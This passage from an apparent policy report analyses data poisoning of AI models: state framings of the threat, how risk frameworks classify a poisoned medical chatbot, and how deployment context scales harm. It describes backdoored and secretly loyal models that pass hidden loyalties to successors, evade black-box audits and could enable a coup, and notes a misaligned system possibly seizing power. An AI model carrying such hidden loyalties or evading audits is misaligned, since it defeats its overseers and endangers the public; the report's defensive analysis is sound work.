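- Political and ideological security. Hostile forces abroad could use GEO to spread rumours, smear the Communist Party and the government, and threaten social stability.
- Data security and sovereignty. Polluted data could distort the statistics that the government and companies use to make decisions.
- Social security and people's livelihoods. False recommendations could lead people to buy dangerous products. Over time, unreliable information could destroy trust, build up social tensions and harm stability.

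Social stability appears in two of the three. In the last, many private losses add up to public distrust, which resembles Hershkovitz's reasoning. In the first, hostile political content is itself the threat. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) attributes this to the Chinese Communist Party's long-standing view of public opinion as a potential political threat. It describes Chinese companies that monitor and manage opinion at home to maintain "social stability".

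### Poison as political language

David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, argues that the word "poison" links a real consumer problem to ideological control. Chinese officials have long described unwelcome material as contamination. They warned of "harmful information" in the early years of the internet, promised to "purify" it, and later attacked "toxic" fan culture. Bandurski says real harms of this kind help justify restrictions that can go too far.

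The timing of events in 2026 fits this account. On 11 March, four days before state television showed the invented wristband, the party's newspaper published a commentary by Miao Wei, a senior member of a national advisory body. Miao listed "model poisoning" among the dangers of AI and warned of "value infiltration", a phrase that Bandurski links to the leadership's fear of hostile Western forces. Bandurski considers the commentary part of a coordinated campaign. In May, MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reported that the internet regulator's four-month campaign would also cover data poisoning.

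The ministry's other warnings are a reason not to rely on its account of how large the danger is. Lingua Sinica describes a review of three years of the ministry's social media posts, which counted more than 30 everyday situations that the ministry had presented as channels for infiltration, including dating apps, Bluetooth earbuds and sea turtles carrying tracking sensors. The fake doctors and false reviews in the GEO trade are still real, but because the ministry treats so many things as threats, Chinese rules against poisoning could remove lawful criticism along with fraud.

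### Elections and trust in democracies

Official guidance in the United States and allied countries is mostly technical. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint publication of their cyber agencies, covers securing data to keep AI results accurate. Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told a US congressional commission that poisoning is a general weakness of machine learning, regardless of a model's country of origin. Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, adds that errors in the data can create a backdoor by accident.

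People in democracies worry that a foreign government could use chatbots to mislead voters. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes AI as a new battlefield on which authoritarian states spread their version of events. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to the Pravda network's sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition. The links could reach voters, analysts and AI models. But the number of links does not show how many people or models relied on them, and the studies of persuasion described earlier found that hidden messages persuaded few people.

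Distrust may be the more realistic danger, because an attacker could weaken confidence in an election without changing any votes. If voters learn that someone has manipulated a popular chatbot, the losing side has a new reason to reject the result.

Governments can also disagree about which answers are manipulated. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) says that China increasingly builds political requirements into AI systems themselves. A democratic government could reasonably consider the resulting answers manipulated, while the Chinese ministry might see them as protecting stability.

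### A model with a secret loyalty

The most serious scenario is a seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes AI systems with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve the public or their owner while working for one person or a small group. Such a system would pursue that person's or group's interests even in situations nobody had planned for, whereas an ordinary backdoor produces a few behaviours that the attacker chose in advance.

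Davidson and colleagues think an executive of a leading AI company is the person most likely to attempt a coup using secretly loyal AI, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try. In their scenario, AI systems have replaced most of the company's engineers. The executive orders these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and few humans are left to notice. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor. Governments and armies test the resulting systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them widely. When the coup begins, military robots obey the executive. The coup might not require control of a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

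Data poisoning is one way to create the loyalty. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought published as a rough research note, describes an insider who hacks the company's systems and adds training data that nobody is tracking. Such an insider has much more access than someone who posts false pages on the web.

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that existing attempts at such deception were basic and easy to discover, and required a lot of technical work. Forethought also thinks these attacks could be catastrophic only with much more capable AI. They answer the objection that nobody could do this now by arguing that defences take years to develop. One of their conditions is also closer to being met, since AI now writes most of the code at leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

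Another objection is that loyalty is harder to teach than a trigger, and *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that it may take far more poisoned data. A model that learns to give one group helpful advice in chats will not necessarily sabotage a military drone program on that group's behalf. But a capable model has already learned from its general training what a loyal agent would do, so the poisoned data may only need to make it act like one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. These models are far from being able to plan a coup, and a check of the training data flagged poisoned examples.

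Defenders also have some advantages. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty must benefit somebody, so defenders can start by considering who that might be. Davidson and colleagues suggest that access to the training data might make such a loyalty easy to detect, but they add that a company may refuse auditors that access or have much stronger AI than the auditors do. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's models could decide the outcome.

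The plotter would also have to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that anyone who tried such a coup would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power. A sensible plotter might therefore hold back. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the same danger but expect some people to go ahead without seeing it.

Most of the important steps in this scenario remain untested. The open questions in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* include whether poisoning at several stages of training would work and whether anyone could detect or remove a loyalty afterwards. The scenario is a good reason to guard training data against insiders, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely such a coup is.

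### Would suspicion alone do damage?

Hershkovitz argues that poisoning can do harm even when it fails. If officials suspect a model has been poisoned, they may slow their decisions, overrule good advice or stop using AI. An attacker could create that suspicion by publicly claiming to have poisoned the model, and the owner would struggle to prove otherwise.

A simple example shows why this fear is reasonable. Suppose that a hospital's AI tool prevents 10 mistakes a month if it is clean and causes 100 if it is poisoned. If p is the probability that it is poisoned, switching it off is the better choice when

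100p > 10(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 9%. A careful manager would therefore switch off a tool that was probably clean, and patients would suffer 10 extra mistakes a month. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies wherever a poisoned model could do much more harm than a clean one does good.

But suspicion also protects people. The doctors in the earlier trial did better when they saw warnings about the AI's advice, and officials who stop trusting a poisoned model stop acting on its errors. The damage from losing trust in a model depends on whether an organisation has kept another way to do the work. A hospital loses some convenience if it still has trained staff and reference books, but it may be in serious trouble if it has dismissed the staff. Hershkovitz lists organisations' responses to suspected poisoning as a subject for future research, so the size of this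 harm is unknown.

People who distrust a model may still trust their government, but they could lose that trust if officials had forced them to rely on the model or hidden its failures.

### Would existing safeguards contain the error?

Engineers design dangerous systems on the assumption that parts will fail. A power company keeps spare capacity because forecasts are sometimes wrong even without tampering, and that capacity protects just as well against a poisoned forecast. Air traffic controllers have radar and radio as well as an anomaly detector. Staheli likewise recommends limiting each AI agent's tools and data and isolating the agent from other systems.

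The best argument against relying on several safeguards is that they may share one weakness. If three independent checks each miss one error in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three rely on the same poisoned source, they could all miss as many as one in ten. Hershkovitz points out that human analysts and AI systems often consult the same public sources, so a person who checks the model's answer may find the same falsehood. Staheli says that many US developers train on overlapping copies of the web, often from one crawler, so a second chatbot may not be an independent check either.

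Safeguards can also cause harm. The equipment that disconnects a power station to protect it leaves customers without electricity. Wrong forecasts at many stations at once could also use up the reserves. Containment looks likely where a physical measurement soon contradicts the model, as on a power grid. It is less certain for intelligence assessments and risk models, whose errors may not become obvious for months.

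### Would an attacker choose poisoning?

States already have more direct ways to cause disruption than poisoning a model. In testimony on threats from China, Lin (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that Chinese cyber attacks during a conflict over Taiwan would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers now use AI to exploit software flaws and break into computer systems. States can also spread propaganda more simply by posting on social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts by supposed Americans against new data centres.

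An attacker using these methods can choose the target and time and can usually see the result. Poison in public data may never reach the intended model, may fade during later training, and may affect the attacker's own country, whose developers use the same web data.

Poisoning does have some advantages over the alternatives. Hershkovitz stresses that it is cheap, hard to trace and possible without breaking into anything, and that a government can hire others to do it. An attacker can also combine it with other methods. A state preparing a cyber attack could spend a little extra on planting false data, and would lose almost nothing if the poisoning failed.

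Poisoning therefore suits people who can wait and who benefit from small effects, such as dishonest sellers, fraudsters and governments that want models to describe them more favorably. It is a poor choice for anyone who needs to cause a blackout on a particular night, unless they already have an insider at the power company. Even then, the insider could probably cause the blackout more directly.

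## How risk frameworks classify the harms of poisoning

Standards bodies, security groups, researchers and governments have published risk frameworks that sort attacks, weaknesses or harms into named categories. A hospital that wants to protect patients from a poisoned chatbot can use one of these frameworks instead of drawing up its own list of dangers. Its choice affects what it tests for and what it records when something goes wrong.

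The invented heart medicine can serve as a test case. In an attack that uses no trigger, an attacker plants web pages that give the daily dose as 100 milligrams instead of 10, and a developer trains a model on them. A hospital puts the model on its website as a medical chatbot. A patient asks it about the dose, takes 100 milligrams and falls ill.

### What the attacker wants

In their guide for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The goal comes first. For models that generate text or images, they define four:

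- Availability breakdown. The attacker disrupts other people's ability to get timely and consistent access to what the model does.
- Integrity violation. The attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker.
- Privacy compromise. The attacker gets at restricted information, such as training data, the model's weights or private documents that it consults.
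- Misuse enablement. The attacker gets around limits that the owner has placed on the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests.

Poisoning is a method, so it can serve more than one of these goals. The guide's index lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy. A backdoor that produces gibberish is an attack on availability, because the chatbot becomes useless whenever the trigger appears. One that makes an agent leak customer records is an attack on privacy. The false dose is an integrity violation of the type called targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers to particular questions.

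The index is incomplete. It lists only prompt injection under misuse, but the guide also describes a poisoned trigger word that unlocks harmful answers to any request, which fits the guide's definition of misuse. A security team that relied on the index alone could overlook poisoning as a way to remove a model's safeguards.

If the false dose came from a web page that the chatbot looked up, the guide would instead class the attack as indirect prompt injection, which includes tampering with documents that a model reads while running. The division makes sense for defenders, because the attacker needs control of a web page instead of the training data.

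None of the four goals indicates how bad the result is. An integrity violation could make a chatbot wrongly prefer one brand of printer, or it could make a chatbot recommend an overdose. Vassilev and colleagues include the severity of the outcome in their definition of risk, but they decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

### How the attack is built

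In a June 2025 review, Fendley and colleagues describe the attack itself in finer detail, using four design choices and six measurements for each attack so that studies can be compared. They found that researchers used the same words for different things. Some called an attack stealthy if the poison was hard to detect, and others if it needed only a small share of the data.

The design choices are which examples to poison, what trigger to add, what the model should do, and how the poison reaches the victim. In their notation, a training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct output. The attacker replaces it with

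(T(x), L(y))

where T adds the trigger and L changes the output. In the medical case, x is a question about the dose and L turns "10 milligrams" into "100 milligrams". No trigger is needed, so T(x) = x, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. The developer trains the model with its own procedure, so this is data poisoning. It would be model poisoning if the attacker controlled the training and handed over the finished model.

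The notation fits fine-tuning better than pretraining, where an attacker usually adds whole documents and there is no separate correct answer to change. Because language is flexible, Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete choices from choices that depend on meaning. Making a model write "100 milligrams" is a concrete task, but they call making it recommend any dangerous dose of any heart medicine a meta-task, and someone has to judge whether each answer qualifies.

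They also point out that almost all researchers have studied poison that inserts or replaces text, and very few have studied deletion. An attacker who removed overdose warnings from a medical data set would leave no false statement for a fact-checker to find.

The six measurements are:

- the attack success rate
- performance on clean inputs
- efficiency, which relates the attack's effect to the amount of poisoned data
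- persistence, such as survival after further training
- whether the poisoned examples still have correct labels
- how well the data or the model escapes detection

These terms help in comparing experiments. The 250-document result in the gibberish study, for example, concerns efficiency and gives little information about persistence. But all six terms measure how well an attack works rather than how much harm it does. A model that names the wrong capital of France 90% of the time would have the same success rate as one that recommends a lethal dose 90% of the time. The review also covers only attacks on training, which leaves out retrieval poisoning.

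### Techniques and their impact

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. ATLAS is organised by tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, and by the techniques used to achieve them. The September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

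MITRE's *Poison Training Data* entry covers changes to data or labels that plant a weakness in a model, but it describes a weakness that a trigger activates later, which does not match the false dose. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* entry fits better because it includes training a model on poisoned data and allows for a change limited to particular topics, concepts or facts.

If the chatbot were an agent that found the dose with a search tool, the nearest entry would be MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers planted documents that contain false information, hidden instructions or both. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers attackers who want to make a data set less useful or less trusted, so that its users waste effort on corrections. Poison Fountain, the project that feeds faulty code to crawlers, has a similar aim.

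Unlike the NIST guide, MITRE's ATLAS has a category for the resulting damage. *External Harms* covers harm outside the attacked system, whether to the organisation, its users or the general public. One overdose could fall into several of its subcategories. The patient's illness would count as user harm. If newspapers reported it, the hospital would also suffer *Reputational Harm*, which MITRE describes as a loss of public trust in an organisation.

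These categories lack detail, however. MITRE's *User Harm* mentions financial and reputational harm to individuals but not physical injury, although its wording could include it. The example under *Societal Harm* is children seeing vulgar content, and a citywide blackout would go in the same category, with nothing to mark it as worse. The general entry on external harms also describes attackers as abusing their access to the victim's system, but someone who only posts false web pages has no such access.

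ATLAS grades its techniques by the evidence for each one. MITRE calls this grade "technique maturity", and a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. The grade helps a security team separate laboratory attacks from ones that criminals already use. It does not measure danger, because an attack untested outside a laboratory could be far more harmful than a common one.

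### Weak points in an application

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes top-ten lists of security risks for software developers. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) defines poisoning as manipulating pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Embedding turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. OWASP calls poisoning an integrity attack because it affects a model's ability to make accurate predictions. NIST takes a broader view, in which poisoning can also threaten availability and privacy.

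One of OWASP's example scenarios closely matches the medical case. A malicious person or a competitor creates false documents for training, and the model's outputs reflect the inaccuracies. The scenario doesn't describe anyone believing those outputs. The backdoor scenario does mention further damage, such as stolen data and hidden commands, of the kinds that security teams normally handle.

A poisoned chatbot can fit several items on the list. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) covers tampered models that a company downloads, and OWASP acknowledges the overlap with poisoning. A false page in the hospital's document search could belong under weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and the wrong answer under misinformation. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which includes an entry on memory and context poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026),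 a leader of that entry describes its central problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it once.

The overlap is acceptable in a list for developers, since different teams may look after downloaded models, document searches and agents' memories. But it makes the list a poor basis for counting harms, because four people could file the same overdose under four headings. The advice under different headings can also conflict. OWASP suggests retrieval to reduce a model's invented answers, but retrieval gives an attacker another place to plant a false dose.

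OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its 2025 list in August 2026. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP describes misinformation as wrong, incomplete or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action.

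That definition describes what happened to the patient much better than the definition of poisoning does, because it includes someone relying on the answer. But it covers wrong answers whatever their cause, including invented facts and ambiguous questions. A hospital that recorded the overdose only as misinformation might improve the chatbot's prompts and never look for the planted pages.

The rankings combine different kinds of evidence, so a change of one place means little. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although it would not be in the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. OWASP explains that fewer successful attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent them. Misinformation is among the leading risks by number of incidents, and some of those incidents could be undetected poisonings.

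### Kinds of harm and their causes

Other frameworks start from the harm to people. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many earlier classifications. It assigns each risk to one of seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, and records its cause in three fields: whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release.

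PromptRiskDB's *Financial and Economic Damage*, a copy of one of these records, covers financial loss from fraud and market manipulation. Its domain is malicious actors and misuse, and its causal fields list the responsible party as "other", the intent as intentional and the timing as after release.

The repository has a subdomain for attacks on AI systems, under privacy and security. The false dose would fit there, with its cause classified as human, intentional and before release. It would also fit under misinformation. If the attacker had planted the page for retrieval, the timing would be after release. The three causal fields help separate sabotage from accident, but they are too coarse to identify poisoning. An employee who secretly altered the model's weights before release would get the same three entries as the outsider who posted false web pages.

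*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies harms by how they come about. It lists three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse of AI, and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from how a system is integrated into its surroundings).

The overdose starts as an attack on an AI system. If a pharmacist saw the prescription and missed the error, a failure of human oversight also contributed. If the hospital had connected the chatbot to its ordering software without a dose limit, the integration contributed too. CSET warns that measures aimed only at the model could neglect oversight and integration. Here, a dose limit in the ordering software would have protected the patient even if nobody had found the poison.

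Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident involves at least one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The overdose counts as an injury to health. The definition gives physical injury more prominence than ATLAS does, but the overdose would fall into the same category if an unpoisoned chatbot had made the number up.

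The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into three broad groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Poisoning is hard to place because it involves both of the first two. If an attacker poisons the model behind a hospital's chatbot, the attacker acts maliciously without ever using the chatbot, which then malfunctions as the attacker intended. The damage could become systemic if many hospitals relied on the same model.

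### European law

The EU's AI Act deals with poisoning attacks and the damage they cause in separate places. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some medical software. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, which the Act calls "data poisoning". The Act uses "model poisoning" for attacks on pretrained components, a meaning similar but not identical to the one Fendley and colleagues use.

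The Act defines a serious incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The definition does not mention poisoning, so if a patient nearly died of the false dose, the event would qualify without proof of an attack.

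### Chinese frameworks and standards

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, distinguishes risks inherent in the technology, risks in its use, and wider effects on society. The first edition, published in 2024, placed poisoned training data in the inherent group. If poisoned data led a model to give a patient a false dose, the poisoning would belong in that group and the patient's injury would belong with risks in use.

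The national standards give more detail. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values" (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property (5)
- violations of other people's rights, including danger to their health (7)
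- failure to meet the needs of services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information (2)

The first group lists undermining social stability in the same item as separatism and harm to national unity. The false dose could fit the first group as false and harmful information, the fourth as a danger to health, or the fifth as content grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge. The choice matters because the standard's checks on training data cover only the first four groups, so a reviewer who thought of the false dose as merely inaccurate would not count it.

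Those checks would probably miss the poison in any case. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or harmful in one of the listed ways. Assessors also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. In the vaccine experiment described earlier, false text was effective at 0.001% of the training data. If the same share of items were poisoned, the chance that a sample of 4,000 contained none would be

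(1 − 0.00001)^4000 ≈ 0.96

and a sample that did contain one would still pass easily. These limits make sense for keeping out sources full of banned content, but an attacker needs far less than they allow. The standard also requires developers to filter all training data and to inspect models regularly for backdoors. An inspection that looked only for triggers would not find the false dose.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a draft that China has since replaced with a final version, lists data poisoning alongside theft and leaks as a risk to training data. An appendix lists 29 kinds of harmful content, including incitement to subversion and violations of privacy. The appendix does not distinguish content that an attacker planted from content that was already common on the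 web.

### The overdose in each framework

The table compares where the same event falls. It assumes that the false dose entered through pretraining and that one patient was injured.

| Framework | Sorts by | Where the overdose falls | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide (Vassilev and colleagues) | Attacker's goal | Integrity violation, targeted poisoning | The patient's injury and its severity |
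| Review by Fendley and colleagues | Design and performance of the attack | Data poisoning with an identity trigger | Whether anyone relied on the answer |
| ATLAS (MITRE) | Technique and impact | Poison AI Model, then User Harm | Physical injury by name, and any scale of damage |
| Top ten for LLMs (OWASP) | Weakness in the application | Data and model poisoning, or misinformation | A single place for both the attack and the injury |
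| MIT AI Risk Repository | Domain and cause | Attacks on AI systems; human, intentional, before release | The method of attack |
| Harm mechanisms (CSET) | How harm comes about | Attack on an AI system, perhaps with failed oversight | The kind of attack |
| OECD incident definition | Kind of harm | Injury to health | The cause |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Broad source of risk | Between malicious use and malfunction | A clear place for attacks on a model |
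| EU AI Act | Legal duties | Data poisoning if the system is high-risk; serious incident if the injury is serious | A link between the two provisions |
| Generative AI standard (Standardization Administration of China) | Harmful content | Danger to health, or inaccurate content | Whether somebody planted the content |

The security frameworks describe poisoning attacks better than the harm they cause. The NIST guide and the review by Fendley and colleagues distinguish a dozen kinds of poisoning but have no category for injury to a patient. ATLAS is a partial exception, though its definitions of harm are only a sentence or two long.

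Frameworks that start with harm also tend not to identify poisoning, but less uniformly. The OECD's definition and the Chinese list of harmful content do not mention it. MIT and CSET include attacks on AI systems but do not separate poisoned data from other kinds of attack. Much of this follows from the frameworks' purposes, since a developer trying to block attacks has little use for a detailed list of injuries, and a government counting injuries cannot wait for a full technical explanation of each one.

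### Why attack and damage need separate labels

Mechanisms and kinds of harm are easier to compare when they are listed separately. CSET's six mechanisms and the OECD's four kinds of harm need ten labels as separate lists. A single list with a category for every combination, such as "injury from data poisoning", would need 24. Many of those would have few or no recorded cases, so nobody could compare them reliably.

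A more serious problem is that people learn about the damage before they learn its cause. A doctor can recognise an overdose within hours, but investigators could take months to find out whether the chatbot learned the dose from planted text, retrieved it or invented it, and they may never be sure. If the only suitable category specified poisoning as the cause, the hospital would have to guess or leave the case unrecorded. The OECD monitor's entry on DuckDuckGo already contains such a guess.

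Separate labels for method and damage also keep people from overestimating the damage when the method is alarming. The invented eye disease and the false report of Donald Trump's death both involved deliberate manipulation, but neither is known to have injured anyone, whereas an ordinary mistake by an unpoisoned chatbot could kill a patient.

However, if a hospital's security staff record an integrity violation and its doctors record an injury, neither group may realise they are dealing with the same event. The cause also affects how many more injuries to expect. An accidental error may affect only one answer, but an attacker who planted one false dose may have planted others. Doctors who know the error was planted would also check the chatbot's advice on other medicines.

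The solution is to keep two labels in one record and note how certain each is. On the first day, the hospital could enter "injury to health, confirmed" and "cause unknown". It would need the developer's help to fill in the cause later. The Chinese draft on training data requires developers to attach the web address or other source to every item they collect. With those records, the developer could search the training data for the false dose, find the pages that contained it and tell the hospital. The hospital could then change the cause to data poisoning and leave the injury entry as it was.

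## How the setting in which a model is used changes the severity

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish would probably do little harm in a public chatbot, where users would notice the fault and ask again. In software that sorts emergency calls, the same backdoor could delay an ambulance. The poisoned data and the model's behaviour are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the deployment context: where people use the model, how many use it, what it has the power to do and who checks its work.

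### What makes the same fault worse

A fault in a model with more users can reach more people. People also tend to notice it sooner, since an expert is more likely to see a falsehood shown to a million people than one shown to fifty.

The severity depends at least as much on what the model is used for. The wrong acne cream usually irritates the skin, while a tenfold overdose of a heart medicine can kill.

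A model with more power to act leaves people less time to prevent harm. A chatbot can only recommend a dose, but an agent connected to a pharmacy can order it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It warns that security risks are spreading from computer networks into the physical world as the two become more connected.

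A human reviewer can stop a bad output only if they have the time and knowledge to disagree with the model, and a source of information other than the model. A doctor who approves 200 prescriptions an hour, for example, can hardly check any of them.

A fault takes longer to detect when it looks normal. A wrong capital city in a model's answer is easy to spot. Hershkovitz argues that poisoned models in power grids and factories are harder to catch, because their errors resemble normal variation or the effects of worn equipment. These models also run whole networks at high speed, and a failure in one sector can spread to others that depend on it.

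A company can reverse some damage, for example by restoring a deleted file or refunding a customer, but it cannot take back leaked medical records. Repairing the model does not undo the harm it has already caused. Deleting a planted web page may prevent new overdoses, but it does not help patients who have already overdosed.

Finally, many products may run on one base model, a general model that companies adapt for their own uses, and share its faults.

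### Estimating how many people are harmed

A simple formula combines four of the quantities involved:

people harmed = uses × share of uses on the poisoned subject × added rate of harmful answers × share acted on unchecked

Suppose that people put a million questions to a public chatbot and 2% of these are about heart medicines. The poison makes an extra 5% of the answers on that subject harmful, and people act on 10% of the harmful answers without checking them. Then

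1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 100 people

All of these numbers are invented. The formula uses the added rate because a clean model also gives some harmful answers, which the poisoner did not cause. It counts every use as a different person and everyone who acts on a harmful answer as harmed, so its result will tend to be too high.

The table changes only the share acted on unchecked and keeps the other three numbers as they were.

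| Product | Share acted on unchecked | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 10% | 100 |
| Doctor's assistant, if doctors catch most errors | 3% | 30 |
| Doctor's assistant, if doctors often defer to it | 35% | 350 |
| Automatic prescriber | 90% | 900 |

The 35% is roughly the rate at which doctors in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. At that rate, the doctor's assistant would do more harm than the public chatbot, whose users often ignore its advice. Putting a doctor between the model and the patient therefore helps only if the doctor actually checks the model's advice, because patients are likely to trust what a doctor prescribes. For the automatic prescriber, the remaining 10% allows for patients and pharmacists who notice the error.

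An automatic prescriber is unlikely to have as many users as a public chatbot. With 10,000 uses instead of a million, the number of people affected falls from 900 to nine. But if the prescriber belongs to a heart clinic, where 40% of uses concern the poisoned subject instead of 2%, the number rises to 180. A small specialised product can therefore do more damage than a popular general one.

Time to detection and shared base models affect the number of uses:

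uses = products × uses per product per day × days until somebody stops the fault

The million uses could come from one chatbot that answers 50,000 questions a day for 20 days. If somebody catches the fault after two days, the estimate falls from 100 people to ten. It rises to 1,000 if ten equally busy products use the poisoned model for the full 20 days.

Multiplying averages can mislead when the quantities are related. Suppose half of the chatbot's users act on 20% of harmful answers and the other half never act on any, so the average is still 10%. If all the questions about heart medicines come from the first half, the poison harms 200 people instead of 100. A pattern like this is quite likely, because people tend to ask about subjects they know little about.

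The formula also counts a person who gets a rash the same as a person who dies, so someone comparing two products has to judge separately how serious the injuries are and whether the victims can recover.

### A backdoor aimed at one critical system

The formula fails completely for a backdoor that waits for one moment in one important place. In another invented example, a grid operator consults a model 100,000 times a year. The backdoor's trigger appears once, the model then always recommends a dangerous switching operation, and there is a 10% chance that nobody stops it. The formula gives

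100,000 × 0.00001 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 people

although that single operation could cut off power to half a million. The formula assumes that each harmful answer harms one person, which is reasonable for medical advice but not for a power grid.

Multiplying the 10% chance of a blackout by the half a million people it would affect gives an expected 50,000 people without power. That estimate is better for comparing risks, but emergency services have to prepare for half a million, because either everyone loses power or no one does.

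The formula also assumes that uses are drawn at random. An attacker who chooses the trigger can choose when the failure happens, for example during a heatwave, when a blackout does the most damage. The harmful-answer rate in ordinary tests would be close to zero and give no warning. Early detection would not limit the damage either, because one use is enough to cause it.

Hershkovitz compares this kind of leap in scale with Stuxnet and NotPetya, cyber attacks in which a single piece of malicious code spread far beyond its intended target. The comparison supports the claim that a small intrusion can have large effects, but those programs copied themselves from machine to machine, whereas a poisoned model reaches other systems only when people copy it, adapt it or connect to it.

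### The three-storey building

To show how a local fault can become a national problem, Hershkovitz pictures an AI system as a building with three storeys:

- Data, where information enters the system and somebody collects, labels and checks it.
- The algorithm, where training turns the data into a model's patterns of behaviour.
- The application, where people and institutions rely on the model's outputs.

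The picture combines two older ideas. Military planners distinguish tactical, operational and strategic levels, which link a single action to a country's aims. Software engineers separate data storage, processing and the part a user sees. Hershkovitz wants security officials and engineers to have a shared way to describe how a problem on one level moves to another.

The false dose of the invented heart medicine enters the training data as a web page. Training encodes it in the model's weights, and a patient then reads it in the model's answer. Retrieval poisoning does not change the weights.

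Hershkovitz concentrates on the data storey because most poisoning happens there and security officials have largely overlooked it, which makes it a good place to start preventing attacks. But most of the factors that determine severity, including the stakes, the power to act and the human checks, belong to the application storey. For example, a hospital that buys a finished model can set a dose limit in its ordering software even though it cannot inspect the model's training text.

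The application storey is also too broad, because Hershkovitz includes deepfakes and automated propaganda accounts in it, and people can make both with an unpoisoned model. A government that used the building to estimate the harm from poisoning would have to leave them out.

### One base model under many products

Developers of base models, data sets and software tools are upstream of the organisations that use them. Hershkovitz calls upstream poisoning a "one-to-many" compromise because one corrupted resource could enter thousands of systems. The earlier scenarios of a poisoned defence model and of a language model shared by several government departments both depend on this kind of compromise. Organisations that adopt a model rarely recheck everything that went into it.

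The reasoning is sound, but little evidence supports it. Hershkovitz calls upstream poisoning one of the most realistic ways to reach national security systems, citing OWASP and MITRE. Their catalogues describe possible attacks but not how often they succeed. The memorandum also acknowledges that attacks on the training of deployed language models remain largely theoretical.

There is better evidence of how widely models are shared. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well.

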